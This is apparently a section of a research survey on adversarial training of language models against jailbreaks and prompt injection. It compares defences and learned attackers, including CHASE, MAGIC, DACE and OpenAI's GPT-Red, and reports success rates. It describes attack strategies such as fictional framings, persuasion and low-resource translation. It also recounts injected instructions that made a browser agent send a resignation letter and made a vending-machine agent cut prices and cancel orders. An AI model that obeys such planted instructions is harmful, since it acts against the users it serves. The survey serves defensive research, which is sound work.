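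*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a much simpler system, a linear transformer, which leaves out the usual nonlinear step in attention. The prompt contains *N* examples of a hidden linear rule, each a list of numbers with the correct result, followed by a new list whose result the model must predict.

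During training, the attacker shifts the embedding of each worked example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the last *M* examples themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for a suffix. Fu and Wang prove a limit on the resulting error:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left( \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} \right) + O(1)$$

The values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the model's embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. *O* leaves out constant factors. A larger ε increases the denominator, so stronger perturbations of the embeddings lower the limit on errors caused by changes to the input. If the matrix is fixed and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17.

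The result helps explain CAT's success but does not predict how robust a real chatbot will be. Training changes the embedding matrix along with everything else, the second term need not shrink, and the actual error may be well below the limit. Fu and Wang also had to replace the training objective with a simpler one that bounds it. Their test attack changes only the end of the prompt, so the theory does not cover rewritten requests, against which CAT did worst on Zephyr.

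The formula suggests that an embedding matrix should not stretch some directions much more than others, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven stretching to CAT. The results on six chatbots were mixed. On Llama 2 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with CAT to 15.6% with the penalty added, but on Vicuna-7B it rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. Vicuna's answers improved, beating a reference model's 65.1% of the time instead of 36.7%, while a Llama 3.1 model's answers got worse.

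These differences may not come from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in the new version, which could explain much of Vicuna's improvement. Changing the penalty's strength had little consistent effect.

CAT's benefit may also depend on what the model has to resist. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to resist hidden instructions in documents that an AI agent reads. It inserted ten vectors into each hidden instruction and tuned them with gradients during training. Six versions of this training left attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on fixed text attacks. The version that reached 2.2% scored 25.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 45.2% with half as many gradient steps. CAT makes small changes to existing tokens instead of adding vectors, so this is not a direct test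 of CAT.

### Natural prompts missing from the training data

Adversarially trained chatbots can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because training searches hard around a small set of requests but misses many natural ways to ask for the same thing.

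They call a prompt data-specific if a harmful answer would be likely to follow it in ordinary text, and model-specific if it mainly works on a particular model. Different models learn from much of the same text, so data-specific prompts should transfer between them. The distinction resembles the common view of black-box and white-box examples, but it depends on what a prompt exploits rather than on how the attacker found it.

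To find such prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text and so can write a prompt that might have led to a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful answers, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each answer. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), then adds continuous perturbations to these prompts, as MixAT does to paraphrases.

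They tested the models on 100 harmful requests. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used an attack that makes up to 1,000 random edits to each request, such as scrambling words, and another that tries prompts from a diffusion model. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
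| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The same published MixAT model had a worst-case score of 15% in the tests by Dékány and colleagues. Adding one attack raised it to 77%, so how informative a worst-case score is depends on the attacks used. On Qwen2.5 14B, the worst-case score was 75% for MixAT with suffixes and 18% for DAT.

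DAT's lead comes entirely from the diffusion prompts, which were generated with the same technique as its training examples. MixAT did slightly better against GCG and PAIR on Llama 3. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a gap in the earlier defences than of DAT's protection against natural prompts in general. Hu and colleagues did not report tests with translated or past-tense requests, even though failures on these motivated the method.

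On Llama 3, DAT answered 46.4% of the XSTest requests, the same share as CAT and almost the same as MixAT, so its robustness did not come from refusing more than the other defences. The ordinary model answered 66.0%. It answered 98.0% in the MixAT study, so the two studies evidently scored XSTest differently.

The two parts of DAT protect against different attacks. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations left random edits with an 88% success rate. CAT reduced that to zero without training on typed edits, just as white-box training had protected the translation model against random edits. But CAT hardly helped against diffusion prompts, even though Hu and colleagues had removed its limit on the size of perturbations and restricted only the number of steps. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a more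 recent variant of CAT that gives harder examples more weight but does not add new natural prompts.

Hu and colleagues also prove that DAT's training loss approximates the loss on real harmful prompts if the diffusion model imitates those prompts closely. If the loss is never larger than *B* and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two average losses differ by at most 2*Bd*. They did not measure *d*, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution the proof applies to.

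Training on 16 effective prompts per harmful answer instead of one lowered the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the success rate was 61%, higher than with one effective prompt. As with random pixel noise on digits, examples that seldom cause a mistake gave little protection. The useful prompts came from a separate model, but Hu and colleagues had to query the model they were training to find them.

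## Training against attackers that learn by trial and error

DAT's diffusion model generated training prompts without feedback on which ones worked. Several teams have since trained the attacking model as well, so that each success or failure changes the attacks it generates next.

### Learning from the target's replies

As in PAIR, the attacker is a language model that rewrites a harmful request, and a judge scores the target's answer. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker writes several versions of the same request and learns from how they compare. If version *i* earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

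$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight versions succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one version succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request, so an attacker that starts out too weak may never improve.

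Training the attacker requires gradients for its weights but not for the target's, so the target can be a closed service. PAIR's attacker has fixed weights and starts over with each request, whereas a trained attacker keeps what it has learned and can write a new attack without first querying the target.

The defender then trains on the attacks that worked, usually along with harmless requests. This is the nested problem that Mądry and colleagues described, except that a learned attacker does the inner search instead of a gradient method. The trainer can repeat the cycle by having the attacker practise on the improved defender.

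### An attacker without templates

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instructed their attacker only to rewrite the request and keep its meaning, without giving it sample attacks or a list of techniques. They trained it against Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 requests, with eight rewrites of each, and ran all the experiments on a single GPU.

To keep the attacker from turning harmful requests into milder questions, as PAIR can, the reward multiplies two scores:

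$$R = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c}{2} \times I$$

Here *r* is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, *s* and *c* measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and *I* measures how well it meets the original request. The last three range from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to the wrong question might score 0.9 for *s* and *c* but only 0.1 for *I*. Its reward would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whereas averaging 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.5.

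To build the defender, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the same Llama model to refuse about 800 rewrites that had worked. Reinforcement learning alone got it to refuse 48% of these rewrites, up from none. They then sampled many replies from the resulting model, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned it on those together with answers to harmless requests.

They tested the defender with five attacks that neither model had trained on. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine a prompt over several attempts, while AutoDAN mutates and recombines prompts. PAP applies persuasion techniques, and the fifth attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. The harm score is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a fully specific and convincing answer. The average score over all five attacks and two sets of requests fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

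The defender did not improve overall against translated requests, whose score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one set and fell slightly on the other. Of the remaining attacks, it improved least against PAIR, whose score fell by 28.3% on one set and 19.9% on the other. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that PAIR adapts to each refusal, while their defender had trained only on single prompts.

The training also made the model less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mainly because its answers in mathematics, science and the humanities got worse. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests but answered only 44.4% of the XSTest requests, and only 8% of those set in a game or a story.

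Two more rounds of attack and defence brought the reduction in the harm score to 66.1% and then 76.0%. The attacker got past the defender more often than before, but the answers it obtained were much less specific and convincing. The paper reports conversation quality only for the first round, so the effect of the later rounds on quality is unknown.

### The same procedure with PAIR's prompts

To find out why the protection was so broad, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender the same way, but with prompts from PAIR instead of the CHASE attacker's rewrites. The table gives the harm scores, averaged over the two sets of requests.

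| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

Training on PAIR prompts defended against PAIR far better than training on CHASE rewrites did, but it did little against other attacks. Excluding PAIR, the average score fell by 9% after training on PAIR prompts and by 51% after training on CHASE rewrites.

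Language models wrote both sets of prompts without access to the target's weights, so the difference cannot be due to black-box origin. A model trained on black-box examples can resist as narrow a range of attacks as R2D2 did after training on white-box suffixes.

Greater variety in the CHASE rewrites is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because Markasserithodi and colleagues did not measure how varied either set was. They report that their attacker settled on fictional framings, which are common in other jailbreaks, so its rewrites may have helped because they resembled the test attacks, even if they were not especially varied. The defender's refusal of harmless questions about games and stories fits this second explanation. However, a set of handwritten role-play prompts still worked 27.8% of the time.

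Some of the test requests may also have been used to train the attacker, because the paper's appendix lists JailbreakBench, one of the two test sets, as a source of training requests. All the results come from one eight-billion-parameter model, with language models as judges.

### Protection against suffixes

CHASE had no defender trained on white-box examples, so it can't show whether white-box or black-box training protects better. Its defender resisted every prompt in a published set of GCG attacks made on other models. The training may not be the reason, because GCG suffixes often fail on a new model anyway and the paper gives no figure for Llama before adversarial training.

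In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a defender only against a learned attacker, then tested it with GCG and PAIR. They first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting a request, then trained the attacker and defender in turn, holding one fixed while the other learned. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 43.9% to 11.3%, and PAIR's fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. Plain requests succeeded slightly more often than GCG on the trained model, at 13.4%, so adding a GCG suffix no longer helped the attacker.

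Black-box training thus reduced the success of a white-box attack more than that of a black-box one. Training on paraphrases had helped Zephyr much less, and GCG still succeeded 55% of the time, but the two results come from different base models, training methods and tests.

It is less clear that the improvement came from the attacker's learning. Wen and colleagues also trained one defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker, and another against a fixed attacker. They compared the defenders on disguised harmful requests, on harmless requests with similar disguises, and on general helpfulness, measured as the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

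| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The simpler methods stopped more attacks in this test. But the model trained without an attacker refused half of the disguised harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. The main benefit of letting the attacker learn was that the model stayed useful. Wen and colleagues' main results don't include GCG tests of the simpler defenders, so those defenders might resist GCG's suffixes equally well.

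### OpenAI's attackers

OpenAI has used learned attackers on its own products, mostly to defend against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. Before settling on an attack, it could try the attack in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions. It produced one email that made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

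This attacker did not use the agent's weights, but it saw reasoning that OpenAI hides from users, so it had more information than an outside attacker would. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it, but did not publish figures on how much more robust it was. OpenAI said one of its long-term aims is to make full use of its white-box access.

OpenAI announced a much larger effort, GPT-Red, in July 2026. It trained an attacker against many defender models at once, using as much computation as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. Defenders earned one for resisting while still completing the user's task, so a defender that simply stopped working would gain nothing.

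OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI does not report in its announcement how many attempts each side made, which matters if a single success counts as breaking a scenario.

GPT-Red's attacks also carried over from a simulation to a live system. It practised on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used the attacks it found on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a second item, which cost over $100, to be sold at that same price, and cancelled a customer's order. The copy closely resembled the real agent, so this is little evidence about transfer between different models.

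OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in environments held out from training. GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so this figure does not measure robustness to unseen attacks.

Other tests gave less extreme results. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injections, which are hidden in places such as web pages and developer tools. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that imitates the target model's reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%.

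The announcement does not compare GPT-Red's attacks with white-box examples as training data. It also gives no results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

GPT-6 followed in October 2026. Bao (鲍), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect prompt injections and 99.99% on a test of whether it puts its developer's instructions first. OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods in both training and testing, so these tests have the same limitation.

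### Transfer and the loss of variety

Learned attackers often work on models they weren't trained against. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter attacker that was trained against GPT-4.1, a closed model, and then tested on three open models from other developers. The table gives the attacker's success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Target | One prompt | Conversation of up to five turns |
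|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (used in training) | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.5% | 86.0% |

Single prompts test transfer better than conversations do, because the attacker writes them before seeing any reply from the target. In a conversation, the attacker adapts to the target's replies, so part of its success comes from attacking the new model directly. Models that other researchers had modified only to remove refusals had success rates of just 14% to 26% on single prompts, so the attacker's skill evidently came from its training.

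Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training these attackers tends to reduce their attacks to a few framings. OpenAI had already written in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that encourage less predictable word choice. One stabilised the word choice but left the dominant strategy unchanged, and the other increased variety only slightly.

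Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss in three runs that trained an attacker and a defender in turn. For each request, Tava took eight attacks, converted them into vectors that represent their meaning, and calculated the average distance between them. If $d_b(u)$ is this distance for request *b* after *u* updates, the share of variety that remains is

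$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Over 24 updates, the three attackers' attacks became 37% to 39% less varied, while the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first few rounds of training to 63% by the end, although in one run several strategies remained common. The attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more similar on this measure of variety. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by about 30%.

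Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then investigated why attacks become less varied. After twelve rounds, an attacker facing a fixed defender kept about half of its variety, while one facing a defender that also learned kept 89%, but updating the defender only delayed the loss. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to repeat itself.

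A narrow attacker could leave the defender open to other attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Tava's first experiment did not test the effect on the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrowing explains why their best defender still failed on 24.0% of a set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks, down from 39.3% before training. MAGIC's defender, trained from the same Qwen model against an attacker with no reward for variety, failed on only 4.3% of prompts from that benchmark, though a different judge scored it. MAGIC's attacker had started with 20 strategies, so varied examples early in training may have been enough to protect the defender.

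### Rewarding variety

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) reward the attacker directly for variety. They sort attacks into a 120-cell grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack. Each new attack receives a bonus based on how much it evens out the spread of stored attacks across the cells. They measure evenness by entropy, $H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of stored attacks in cell *b*, and divide the gain in *H* by the largest gain that any single attack could have produced.

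If there are only two cells, one with three attacks and the other with one, *H* is 0.56. A new attack in the emptier cell raises *H* to 0.67, the largest possible gain, and earns the full bonus. A new attack in the fuller cell lowers *H* to 0.50 and earns nothing. Rewording an old attack earns no bonus because the attack stays in the same cell.

The defender can forget how to resist old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. Yu and colleagues therefore store successful attacks and mix them into later training. They estimate an attack's chance of working as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$, where *s* and *f* are its recorded successes and failures. An attack with one success starts at 2/3 and drops to 1/3 after three failures. Older results gradually count for less because the defender has changed since then. The trainer mostly picks attacks with high estimates but sometimes retries uncertain ones.

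Yu and colleagues compared their attacker with MAGIC's on four models that neither attacker was trained against, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model from Google.

| Attacker | Average success on the four models | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 43.9% | 29.5% |
| MAGIC, 300 steps | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| DACE, 150 steps | 63.5% | 59.8% |
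| DACE, 300 steps | 67.7% | 65.0% |

With continued training, MAGIC's attacker became worse than an untrained one, while DACE's kept improving. Longer optimisation had also made GCG suffixes and image perturbations transfer less well, so this problem evidently affects black-box attackers too. The result on Gemini is slightly less surprising than it looks, because DACE's attacker first learned from examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model of the same family.

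Variety may not fully explain why DACE transfers better. Late in training, its attacker used 88% of the cells in the grid and MAGIC's used 46%. But the entropies were 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to spreading attacks evenly over about 32 and 29 cells, so DACE's attacker rarely used most of its extra cells.

The defenders differed less than the attackers. These are the success rates of five attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, including AutoDAN-Turbo, a version of AutoDAN that builds its own library of strategies.

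| Training | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.6% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 63.8% | 75.0% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 11.3% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 54.7% |
| DACE | 12.2% | 10.3% | 17.8% | 33.4% | 42.8% |

DACE did better than MAGIC on every measure, but by only one or two points on GCG and TAP. The gap was wider on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where GCG succeeded 22.8% of the time against MAGIC and 7.5% against DACE. Both remained vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns, which eventually succeeded on 85.4% of requests for MAGIC and 79.1% for DACE, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary 7B model.

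An attacker's success rate also does not reliably predict how useful its attacks are for training. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes an experiment with two learned attackers that plant instructions for AI agents. The researchers trained an agent on each attacker's output, then tested it on different tasks with three attacks it had not seen. Collecting more successful attacks did not necessarily make the agent more robust. By the same reasoning, GPT-Red broke nearly every model it faced, but this does not show that its attacks were the best to train on.
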